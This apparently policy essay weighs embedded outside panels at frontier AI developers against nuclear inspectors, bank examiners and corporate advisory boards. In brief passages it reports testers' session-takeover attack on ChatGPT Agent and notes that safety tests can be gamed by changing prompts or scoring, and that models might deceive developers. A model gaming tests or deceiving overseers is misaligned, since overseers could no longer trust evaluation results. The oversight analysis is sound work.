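In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, access to major new models before and after release, for testing and joint research. That autumn the institute and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, together tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its knowledge of biology, its skill at hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards resisted attack.

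These agreements can give government staff deep access to a model. OpenAI said in a September 2025 account of its work with the two institutes that British testers had used "helpful-only" versions and could read a safety monitor's reasoning, which users never see. American testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

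Remote cooperation worked well here. The testers found a specific problem, the company could reproduce it, and the fix took little effort. But the same testers would probably not have learned of a disagreement between two research teams about an odd training run.

A company can also decide not to take part. On 9 September 2026, three days before Amodei's essay appeared, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing. The company turned down a public body in the same week that it promised private evaluators a permanent place in its offices. It may have had good reasons, and one refusal does not end a working relationship. But the refusal shows that voluntary access depends on the company's consent each time, even at a developer that is unusually open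 in other ways.

Money may make the private route more attractive. The British government gave the taskforce that became its institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. Those figures are old, but they give a sense of scale. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend at least $400 million a year on average on evaluation over the next five years. A company can also add testers by signing another contract, without waiting for a government budget.

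### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can investigate companies that provide general-purpose AI models without their consent. The EU's AI Act placed duties on these companies from August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if the Commission suspects a serious EU-wide risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

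The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or refusing access to its model. No American arrangement now in force gives officials comparable power over a frontier model.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, may begin a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access to a model. This provision comes fairly close to continuous dialogue, but it only serves to prepare for a particular evaluation.

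The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the AI Office if they think a model poses a serious risk. Because they advise the regulator and not the company, they are closer than an embedded panel would be to someone who can act on a warning, but they have less access to the facts that would prompt one. The two panels could be connected fairly naturally, since a member of an embedded panel who saw a danger could tell the scientific panel, which already has a legal route for alerting the AI Office.

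In 2025, many leading developers signed a code of practice that helps companies show they comply with the Act. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models and usually have to involve independent outside evaluators. These reports contain more than the public sees, but officials receive them as finished documents, mostly around the time a model enters the market. The office also has many other tasks and had only about 125 staff in 2025.

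### What readers can check for themselves

The general public learns more about American developers through California's SB 53 than through any other law. Since January 2026, it has required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million.

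The law does not require anyone independent to check these documents. Companies may redact them to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. A prosecutor could ask for that text, but would first need some reason to suspect that the public version was wrong. METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports suggests that readers could rarely provide such a reason.

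In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests of the model, and the absence of any public reports of the model automating a key field, supported it.

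A miscounted answer is a small error that a reader of the published report would probably not have caught. METR reviewed Anthropic's report with access to additional non-public material, then wrote a second review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both reviews. This is modest evidence that a developer will correct its account when someone who has seen the underlying material points out a mistake.

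The August report raised a subtler problem that a rule against false statements would not easily catch. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly be above two.

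METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it would have been equally consistent with a factor of 1.3, which would mean a very different situation at the company. Only someone who had read both versions could see how much the public one left out.

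### Which parts of an embedded panel already exist?

By early December 2026, Anthropic had put several features of an embedded panel into practice, mostly for METR's team.

| Feature | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A lasting place inside the company | Exists at Anthropic, by the company's choice |
| Access to staff and internal records | Exists at Anthropic, at roughly the level of its own risk teams |
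| Freedom to publish criticism | Exists at Anthropic, subject to redaction |
| Outsiders at every leading American developer | Promised by the accord's six signatories, as auditors with undefined access |
| Advice on future research | Not part of the evaluators' announced role |
| A duty on the company to answer advice | Not in the announced terms |
| Protection against removal | None in American law |
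| Legal powers to fall back on | Exist in the EU, for officials who work outside the company |
| Members from public bodies | None in Anthropic's announced arrangements or the accord's deadlines |

The practical arrangements for letting outsiders into AI companies are further along than a reader of the legislative proposals might expect. Anthropic has had to decide which systems an outsider may use, what employees may tell that person, and which secrets the outsider must not publish. A public body that wanted to place someone in a developer's offices could start with those terms.

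METR decides for itself what to investigate, and no parliament or regulator can instruct it to look at something else. Nor does anyone in government have a right to see the evidence that Anthropic removed from the November assessment. CAISI and the British institute employ people who could understand that evidence, but their agreements with developers focus on testing models. Placing even one of their staff alongside METR's six would combine, for the first time in a frontier developer, an employee's view of the company with a duty to the public.

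## What have resident inspectors and bank examiners achieved?

American nuclear plants and large banks have for decades had officials with daily access to the company and a duty to the public, an arrangement that would be new to frontier AI. The best statistical evidence comes from banks. Those that get more attention from supervisors take less risk than similar banks and grow about as fast. But at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant and at Silicon Valley Bank, officials saw warning signs and did not act on them in time.

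### Inspectors who stay at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to inspect nuclear plants from its regional offices. Inspectors spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, so they relied heavily on the owners' records and statements, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites*, a 1979 report by what is now the Government Accountability Office. In June 1974, officials began a trial in which two inspectors based at or near reactor sites covered four sites between them. The NRC permanently adopted resident inspectors in 1977 and assigned 20 to plants the next year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

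After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came under great pressure to expand the resident inspector programme. The expansion slowed at first, because the agency had to divert staff to the accident. By the NRC's count, it had 40 inspectors on site at the end of September 1979, against a goal of 49, and planned to have 157 a year later. By 1981, every operating plant had a resident inspector.

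GAO warned the NRC against sending out underqualified and undertrained people to meet its deadline. For example, residents trained on a simulator of one manufacturer's reactor but might then go to a plant designed by another company. A government that rushed officials into AI companies after an accident could make the same mistake, with fewer qualified candidates to choose from.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now has about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. Besides their daily rounds, they hear safety complaints from plant employees, make the agency's first assessment of any incident, and sometimes inspect at night or on weekends. NRC regulations require that they have an office where nobody can watch or overhear them, and the same access to the plant as regular employees.

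In 1979, a regional inspector could need half an hour to get into a plant, which gave managers time to prepare, while a resident could walk into the control room without an escort. But residents mostly worked the day shift, and GAO estimated that covering a plant around the clock would take five or six inspectors. GAO thought that many were unnecessary, because residents lived only minutes away and did not run the plant in an emergency. A panel in an AI company would have similar gaps, including at night, when AI agents keep running.

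GAO also found that NRC officials disagreed about whether residents should give advice. Some thought a resident who saw a problem developing should tell the owner before it became a violation. Others thought residents should only observe and report, even if they saw during an accident that someone had left a safety valve open. This question wouldn't arise for members of an advisory panel, because giving advice is their job, but they would still need to know whom to tell in an emergency.

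### How long should an inspector stay?

The NRC limits residents' time at one plant because they may come to identify with the people they inspect. It originally planned to move them at least every five years. But according to GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors*, moving cost a resident an average of $7,700 that the government did not reimburse, and the agency delayed enforcing the rule because it feared that many would resign. In 1997, NRC staff reported that residents had less experience on average than in the past and that departures had risen for four years in a row.

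The agency later raised the limit to seven years, and then to ten in September 2025. The Commission said it made the latest change because the posts were hard to fill (Safford 2025, *Staff Requirements*). It told staff to assess later how the change had affected recruitment and retention, but did not ask for a similar study of objectivity.

As further safeguards, the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires each resident to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, and managers to assess every inspector's objectivity annually. A panel could adopt both practices cheaply, although a developer might object to a visitor from a competitor's panel.

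### Have residents made plants safer?

King (2026) reports in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that American nuclear plants have become safer by several measures. Events that noticeably raise the risk of damage to a reactor core fell by about 60 per cent between 2000 and 2024. Sudden reactor shutdowns have been about half as common since 2020 as in the first five years of the century. The average yearly number of inspection findings above the lowest level of significance has been about 70 per cent lower since 2015 than in the years before.

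Residents may deserve some of the credit, but these figures don't show how much. Every plant had residents throughout the period, so there are no plants without them to compare against. Owners also improved their equipment, and the NRC changed how it scores some security findings. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems. The claim is plausible, but it comes from someone inside the programme.

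The NRC has used the improvement as a reason to inspect less. In March 2026, it approved changes that, together with other recent and proposed ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the agency's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The previous programme took about 2,012 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors, roughly one person's working year. Inspectors will now do some inspections remotely when documents and interviews are enough.

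The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept at least two residents at every plant and gave them some of the work that regional teams used to do. Even the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, speaks well of this part of the system. Its *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* describes the United States as the only country that requires two full-time residents at each plant. Other countries therefore run plants without such a rule, so it can't be essential to safe operation.

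Some senators doubt that the NRC has fully considered the effects of its reforms. In a September letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked whether the agency had assessed how all its recent changes combined would affect safety and independent oversight. The results of the lighter inspections will take years to appear, because serious events at nuclear plants are rare.

### Davis-Besse

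On 5 March 2002, workers repairing cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio happened to find a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which plants of this type add to their cooling water, had leaked through cracked tubes and corroded the steel. The hole covered 20 to 30 square inches and went through all 6.63 inches of the steel, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed for the job, was holding back the pressurised water.

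GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. Nuclear Engineering International reported that an NRC inspection team found there had been evidence of the corrosion since at least 1998, and the operator had missed several chances to find it.

The inspectors who worked at the plant had also seen evidence of the problem. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, a resident inspector saw a photograph, which GAO later reprinted, of rust and boric acid on the reactor's lid. Inspectors also knew of other signs of leaks and corrosion. But GAO found that they did not recognise how important the signs were and did not fully report them to others in the agency. The residents had the kind of access that supporters of embedded panels want. A corrosion specialist who had never visited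 the plant might have understood the photograph at once, but nobody sent it to one.

The NRC had a second chance in autumn 2001. Other plants had found dangerous cracks in the same kind of tubes, and the agency wanted Davis-Besse to inspect its own by the end of the year. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but agreed to let it run until February. GAO concluded that the agency had relied partly on an estimate that understated the risk.

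The NRC's own inspector general was harsher, concluding in late 2002 that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the delay, and that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The NRC's chairman disputed this account. The agency also objected to GAO's report, writing in a letter that the draft did not give a balanced picture of its actions (NRC, 2004).

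In 2006, the operator admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information in 2001 about earlier inspections of the lid, and it agreed to pay $28 million. Residents could have checked some of those claims, but they would first have needed a reason to doubt them.

An internal NRC task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The Davis-Besse plant stayed closed for more than two years. In 2004, GAO was still not convinced that the NRC would fully deal with the causes, CBS News reported.

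### How examiners supervise the largest banks

Two federal agencies supervise most of the largest American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter, and the Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own them. The Federal Reserve delegates daily supervision to its twelve regional banks, which each have teams for the companies in their district. Since 2012, a national committee has coordinated the Federal Reserve's supervision of the very largest companies.

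Until the early 1990s, examiners typically visited once a year to judge the quality of a bank's loans on that day. They now meet managers frequently and read internal reports, focusing on how the bank manages risk, according to *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016).

Examiners give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). When they find a problem, they usually issue a confidential "matter requiring attention", or "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. The bank then writes a plan to fix the problem, and supervisors approve the plan and follow its progress. If the bank is too slow, supervisors can take public enforcement action, impose fines, or restrict the bank's growth, mergers and dividends.

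This sequence resembles the "comply or explain" procedure that a panel might use, but a bank that disagrees cannot just explain why and carry on. Confidentiality lets both sides speak frankly, but it also makes it hard for depositors, investors and legislators to tell whether supervisors are doing their job.

The OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in one London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left information about these trades out of its regular reports, and that examiners had not followed up when the office repeatedly broke its own risk limits. The examiners had paid little attention to that office. An AI company has fewer employees than JPMorgan, but a panel of seven could overlook a research team just as easily.

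Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, assigns staff to particular firms but generally keeps them in its own offices. They study the firm's data, interview its directors and specialists, and visit when they need to. Traditionally, the authority's senior staff have met once a year to agree on each firm's main risks, and then written to its board about what they expect the firm to do. As a bank's condition worsens, the authority moves it through five stages of increasingly forceful intervention.

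This system is also continuous and dedicated, in Bennett's sense, but it has no permanent desks. Britain and the United States differ in so many other ways that we would learn little about the value of permanent desks from comparing their bank failures. Research on American supervisors' offices is more informative. Hirtle and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that banks take more risk and earn less after a nearby supervisory office closes. Closing an office may also reduce the total time supervisors spend on a bank, so the studies don't prove that distance itself matters.

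### What extra attention does to a bank

The effects of supervision are hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on the riskiest banks, so a simple comparison could make supervision appear to cause the risk. Hirtle and colleagues got around this problem by using the Federal Reserve's district map, which has hardly changed since the Federal Reserve Act of 1913.

Each regional bank gives extra attention to the largest companies in its district, but districts differ greatly in the size of their banks. A company that ranks fourth in one district might rank tenth in another, where it would receive much less attention for reasons that have little to do with how risky it is.

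Federal Reserve time records from 2006 to 2014 confirmed the pattern. Top-ranked companies received at least twice as many hours from examiners as their peers, after allowing for size, complexity, performance and confidential ratings. The top group in each district was the five largest companies and any others close in size to the fifth.

The researchers then matched each top-ranked company with two similar companies in other districts that did not rank near the top. They compared the companies' performance between 1991 and 2014, using 2,959 quarterly observations of top-ranked companies.

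| Measure | Companies that received more attention, compared with their matches |
|---|---|
| Loans that borrowers had stopped repaying | About 25 per cent lower |
| Chance of a quarter among the worst 5 per cent for such loans | Less than half as high |
| Volatility of profits | About 40 per cent lower |
| Average profitability | About the same |
| Growth in loans and assets | Slightly faster, but possibly by chance |
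| Capital held against losses | No significant difference |

The differences were largest in bad times for the industry, when a bank failure does the most harm. The researchers estimate that banks with 20 per cent more supervisory hours have earnings that are 9 to 10 per cent less volatile. This lowers the risk of default by the same amount as raising the bank's capital ratio by 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

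This is the strongest evidence that close attention from officials can reduce risk at little cost to the company. However, the result for bad loans is statistically weaker than the result for profits, and measures based on share prices are weaker still. Failures were too rare to study. The study excluded the very largest banks because other districts had no comparable ones, and the largest company that remained had just under $100 billion in assets. The results therefore do not cover the giant banks that most resemble frontier developers in importance. The study also could not rule out that other differences between the companies, such as how much competition they faced, explained the results.

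Another study, included in a survey of this research by the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, measured the effects of a sudden drop in supervision. In 1983, the office that supervised savings institutions in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not follow. Kandrac and Schlusche found that the institutions then took more risk, which led to costlier failures. The move had nothing to do with the institutions' condition, so the drop in supervision is the most likely cause.

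The effect on growth is less certain. Most of the earlier studies that Hirtle and colleagues review found that stricter examiners are associated with slower lending or tighter loan standards. Those results are compatible with their own finding if attention and strictness are different things. Spending more time at a bank may help a supervisor understand it better and ask for more useful changes, whereas only applying a harsher standard makes the bank lend less.

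Nobody knows which part of the extra attention reduced risk. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervision strengthens a bank's own risk managers in arguments with colleagues who want quick profits. An embedded panel might help an AI company's safety staff in the same way. An engineer who wants to delay a launch is more likely to be heard if an outsider will ask next week how the company responded to the objection. But people at every bank in the study knew that the supervisors' agency could also impose a fine, so the results cannot show that questions alone would have reduced risk.

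### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held deposits for technology start-ups and invested much of the money in long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, frightened customers withdrew $42 billion. The bank expected them to ask for about $100 billion more on 10 March, and regulators closed it that morning.

Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers and directors first. It also found that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and that when they did find problems, they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

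The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In late 2021, examiners found basic weaknesses in how it prepared for sudden withdrawals, but they kept rating its liquidity as satisfactory. They noted weaknesses in its handling of interest-rate risk in three yearly examinations, but did not issue a formal finding about them until November 2022. They were preparing to lower the related rating when the bank collapsed. Staff had also started work on a formal agreement to make the bank improve, but never delivered it.

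The bank had meanwhile made its interest-rate risk look smaller by changing the assumptions in its model. A developer could similarly make its AI model look safer by changing how a safety test prompts the model or scores the answers. Panel members should therefore ask to see earlier versions of a test whenever a result improves suddenly.

Supervisors told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion, though no written policy required this. The NRC's inspector general had described a similar reluctance at Davis-Besse two decades earlier. In both cases, officials could have forced the company to act, but they waited for better evidence because a mistaken intervention would have been costly and embarrassing.

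An advisory panel might find it easier to speak early, because its warning would not close a plant or restrict a bank. Its members can raise a concern with much less evidence than an official needs to justify an order. The best arrangement may be a panel that warns early and a regulator that can step in if the company does nothing, provided the regulator does not wait for certainty either.

### Lighter bank supervision since 2025

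American bank regulators have since moved towards narrower supervision. In October 2025, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, proposed limiting most formal findings to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances and to actual violations of law. In principles published in November, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and pay less attention to procedures and documentation. The Federal Reserve also made it easier for a large bank with one poor rating to count as well managed.

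The Federal Reserve planned to shrink the supervision and regulation staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. These staff set policy for the examiners at the regional Reserve Banks and oversee their work.

Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, has argued that examiners let paperwork distract them from basic financial dangers. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports this argument. Many of the 31 findings against the bank concerned governance and controls, and supervisors issued a formal finding on the interest-rate risk that helped destroy it only four months before it failed. But the review also found that supervisors had waited too long to act. A rule that makes them show likely financial harm before issuing a finding could make them wait longer.

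A similar rule would leave officials in AI companies with very little to do. Examiners can often calculate how much a bank would lose if interest rates rose by two percentage points, but nobody can yet do the same for the chance that a new model will deceive its developers. Outsiders therefore have to judge the company partly by its procedures: who can stop a training run, what happens to a safety complaint, and how staff choose their tests.

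### What carries over to AI companies

The nuclear and banking records support giving a few officials long-term responsibility for one company, but also suggest that those officials need colleagues elsewhere. In 1979, GAO recommended that resident inspectors supplement the NRC's regional teams, not replace them, because regional specialists could compare many reactors. An AI panel would likewise need specialists outside the company, and permission to send them evidence like the Davis-Besse photograph.

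The measured benefits of bank supervision do not carry over directly to an advisory panel, because all the banks in the study by Hirtle and colleagues faced supervisors with legal powers. The study compared banks that received more supervision with banks that received less. Supporters of panels can use it to argue that giving officials who have some authority more time inside AI companies is worthwhile, but it is much weaker evidence for a panel that can only advise.

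Frontier AI also lacks agreed measures of risk like those used in nuclear power and banking. Nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor core would suffer damage, and bankers compare a bank's capital with its possible losses. Such measures can be wrong, as the estimate for Davis-Besse was. Panel members could partly make up for the lack of agreed measures in AI by settling with the company, before a test begins, what result would be a reason to stop.

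Nuclear residents also have the advantage that a reactor runs for decades with much the same equipment, so what they learn in their first year is still useful in their fifth. An AI developer may replace its main model several times in that period. Long-serving panel members would still learn how the company makes decisions and which managers give straight answers, but they would have to keep relearning the technology.

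Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings suggest a practice that would need no legal powers. A panel could keep one list of every unresolved concern, with the date members first raised it, and show the whole list to the directors each month. A manager can easily explain away one late fix, but would find it harder to explain why the list has tripled in a year.

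## What happened when outsiders were given seats inside companies?

Some outsiders have had a seat in the meetings where a company makes its decisions, with either a vote or a right to advise, rather than studying those decisions from outside as resident inspectors and bank examiners do. Some directors with full voting rights achieved very little, while some advisers with no vote persuaded a company to hold back a product.

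### Government directors at the Union Pacific

Congress created the Union Pacific Railroad Company in 1862 to build much of the first railway across the American West. Private shareholders owned it, but it depended on gifts of public land and loans of government bonds worth $16,000 to $48,000 per mile of track. The president appointed two of its directors. In 1864 Congress doubled the land grant and raised the number of government directors to five, alongside fifteen elected by the shareholders.

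The five had unusually good access on paper. In the 1864 Act, the U.S. Congress required the company to put at least one of them on every standing and special committee. They had to visit the whole line often enough to understand its condition, answer questions from the Secretary of the Interior, and tell him, unprompted, anything else his department ought to know. The company's board set the pay for their time, which gave the people they were watching some influence over them.

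But the men who controlled the Union Pacific also held shares in a construction firm, Crédit Mobilier, and used it to build the line at inflated prices. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, the contracts drained money from the railroad to its directors. The outsiders' seats on every Union Pacific committee did not give them a place at Crédit Mobilier.

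One government director, James Brooks, understood the scheme well. Brooks, who was also a congressman from New York, obtained 50 Crédit Mobilier shares in early 1868 for much less than they were worth, along with $5,000 of Union Pacific bonds, and put them in his son-in-law's name. After newspapers exposed the scheme in 1872, the U.S. House of Representatives appointed five members to investigate whether Oakes Ames, a congressman and leading figure in both companies, or anyone else had bribed its members. The investigators concluded that Brooks had known all along how the two companies dealt with each other, and recommended expelling him and Ames. The House instead voted to condemn them, by 174 to 32 in Brooks's case.

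Congress then ordered a lawsuit to recover the excess profits, and the Supreme Court rejected it. The government had directors but owned no shares, so the court treated it as a lender whose loan was not yet due. The government therefore had no right to interfere in the company's dealings with others as long as the company met its obligations to the government.

The directors' reports do not seem to have circulated widely either. In January 1886 the Senate asked for a copy of every report the directors had made since they were first appointed more than 20 years earlier, which suggests that senators had no complete set. President Cleveland sent the copies the next month in a *Special Message*.

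The law gave more power to a separate group of officials who had no seat on the board. Three commissioners examined each finished stretch of track, and the company normally received the government's bonds for it only after they had certified the work. But the commissioners certified the quality of the track and not the price, so they were no better placed to stop the overcharging.

### Three seats out of fifteen at COMSAT

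A century later, Congress used the same device for the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT. *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, the part of the 1962 Act that set up the company, made it a profit-making business and specified that it was not a government agency. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors to three-year terms with the Senate's consent. Telephone and telegraph companies that owned shares initially elected six more, and the other shareholders elected the remaining six.

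Levin (1965), in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, called the company an experiment in industrial organisation. Congress tried to build responsibility into the firm itself, through the make-up of its board and rules on who could own its shares, rather than rely mainly on the industry's regulator, the Federal Communications Commission. Levin also recorded doubts about the three presidential directors. Their presence might make it hard for the United States to deny responsibility if the company caused trouble abroad, and small investors might think the government had endorsed the shares.

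The Act did not explain how the presidential directors' job differed from that of the other twelve. Herman Schwartz examined the problem in a 1965 Harvard Law Review article on government-appointed directors in private corporations. Unlike the Union Pacific's government directors, COMSAT's had no statutory duty to report to a minister. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-624* (1962) instead required the president to provide for "continuous review" of the company's activities. The three directors also had too few votes to carry a decision alone. Employees' representatives in Germany, by comparison, hold up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies.

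Presidents did not always choose people likely to see things differently from the rest of the board. For example, the White House (1975) announced the reappointment of Frederic Donner, a former chairman of General Motors. Like the directors whom shareholders had chosen, he knew a great deal about running a large company.

COMSAT launched its first commercial satellite in 1965 and helped build a successful international network. The directors appointed by the president may have contributed, but there is little public sign that they changed any decisions. Other government bodies had more obvious influence: NASA launched the satellites, the State Department took part in foreign negotiations, and the Federal Communications Commission regulated prices.

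Some COMSAT directors also had employers with a stake in the board's decisions. Joseph Charyk, the company's first president, recalled in an interview published by COMSAT History that directors from the telephone companies stayed out of discussions about exactly how COMSAT should enter the American domestic market. That protected the company from a conflict of interest but excluded the people who knew the market best. An embedded panel would face the same trade-off if, for example, a member's agency was investigating the company.

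### When other directors fear the state

A government director with one vote can still dominate a board if the other directors are afraid to oppose the government. An essay published by the American law firm Young Conaway (2017) argues that opposing such a director means opposing "the will of a nation". The other directors worry that the government will use regulation to block their plans or have them replaced, so they put its wishes ahead of the interests of the shareholders they are supposed to serve. The essay cites the government's role in financial institutions after the 2008 crisis as an example.

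This argument fits China's internet companies much better than it fits COMSAT. In April 2021, a company owned by three state bodies bought 1 per cent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which created TikTok. One of the three was a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. For 2 million yuan, about $300,000, the state company got the stake and the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. It chose Wu Shugang, an official from the regulator.

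The subsidiary held important licences for ByteDance's Chinese services, including Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. ByteDance has said that the shareholding does not affect TikTok's operations outside China. A similar state company had bought 1 per cent of a subsidiary of the social network Weibo in 2020. Weibo told American investors that the state's director at that subsidiary could veto certain decisions about content and future financing.

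Very little is publicly known about what these directors have done with their seats, and the effect of a seat is hard to separate from the power Chinese regulators already had. In 2018, three years before the state took its stake, ByteDance permanently closed a popular joke-sharing app on regulators' orders. A director can explain what the state wants before the company makes a costly mistake, which may be convenient for both sides.

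A government could misuse an embedded panel in much the same way, for example by pressing a developer to change what its chatbot tells users about the ruling party. The panel's terms could guard against this by excluding the political content of a model's answers from the panel's remit and requiring members to put all their advice in writing.

The United States government also reshapes some companies' boards. *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (2018) describes a Pentagon agency that asks companies to entrench their boards, waive the duty of loyalty and hire people with little business experience to run them. The agency does this mainly when a foreign owner controls a company that does classified work. Companies agree because they would otherwise lose access to that work. The directors have the narrow task of keeping secrets and sensitive decisions away from the foreign owner,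 so it is fairly easy to tell whether they are doing it.

### Google's council and Axon's board

Technology companies have usually asked outsiders for advice without giving them a vote. On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on difficult questions about AI, such as facial recognition and fairness. The council was supposed to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

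More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member of the company's council, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting, saying it could not work as intended in the current environment.

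Google had chosen every member, so a dispute about one of them was also about Google's judgement, and the company could end it by abolishing the council. If a legislature or university had nominated James, employees might have been just as angry, but Google would have had to raise the matter with that institution. Even without the dispute, the members would have struggled to learn much about a company of Google's size in four meetings.

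Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had more success at first. It set up an AI ethics board in 2018 and consulted members about products still in development. In 2019 the board publicly advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was not reliable enough and worked less well for some groups. Axon could have ignored this advice, but it followed it and agreed not to sell the product at that time.

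Three years later, Axon asked the board about a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. Members voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June 2022, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a plan that went well beyond the trial the board had rejected. Members had learned of the announcement shortly beforehand and pleaded with the company to hold back.

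Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project on 5 June, and nine of the board's twelve members announced their resignations the next day. The board's objections probably contributed to the pause, though Axon was also facing heavy public criticism. By resigning, the nine drew attention to their objections but gave up any say in what Axon did next. In December 2025, police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, which the original board had opposed in 2019.

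Members of an embedded panel could protest without giving up their places for good, because they would work for outside institutions. A public body could suspend its participation, explain why in public, and send its members back once the company had dealt with the problem. This would work only if the panel's founding document kept the seats open in the meantime.

### What Meta's Oversight Board can and cannot change

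Meta's Oversight Board has lasted longer than either of these bodies, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company. In a recent case, Meta had taken down a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, and the board overturned that decision, according to a founding member writing in Just Security.

The board's wider recommendations don't bind Meta, but the company must respond to them publicly, normally within 60 days. A board committee tracks what Meta then does and publishes an assessment, so readers can see when Meta has accepted a recommendation but not carried it out. The founding member wants to go further and let the board present its annual report directly to Meta's directors, and through them to shareholders before their annual meeting.

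The board has had trouble getting complete information from Facebook. When it reviewed the company's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven. Facebook also told the board little about "cross-check", a system that gave extra review to posts by prominent users. Later that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that the system covered millions of people. The board then said publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. Facebook asked the board to review the system, and in December 2022 the board recommended more than 30 changes.

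The board could put pressure on Facebook after the newspaper's report because it could publish on its own and the company could not simply dismiss its members. But it needed an employee to leak documents first. Board members do not work inside Meta, and cases reach them one at a time. An embedded panel with access to staff and records would have been more likely to hear about a system that affected millions of users.

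Meta also makes its largest decisions without the board's approval. In January 2025, it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later, the board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and not showing publicly that it had studied their effects on human rights. The founding member also spoke out against the new policy and remained on the board.

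A similar split between single cases and general policy could easily arise at an AI company. A developer could let outsiders make binding rulings on individual complaints, such as whether it should have closed a user's account, and still decide alone how fast to train its next model. Most of the questions an embedded panel would exist to discuss are about general policy.

### What employees said about public participation

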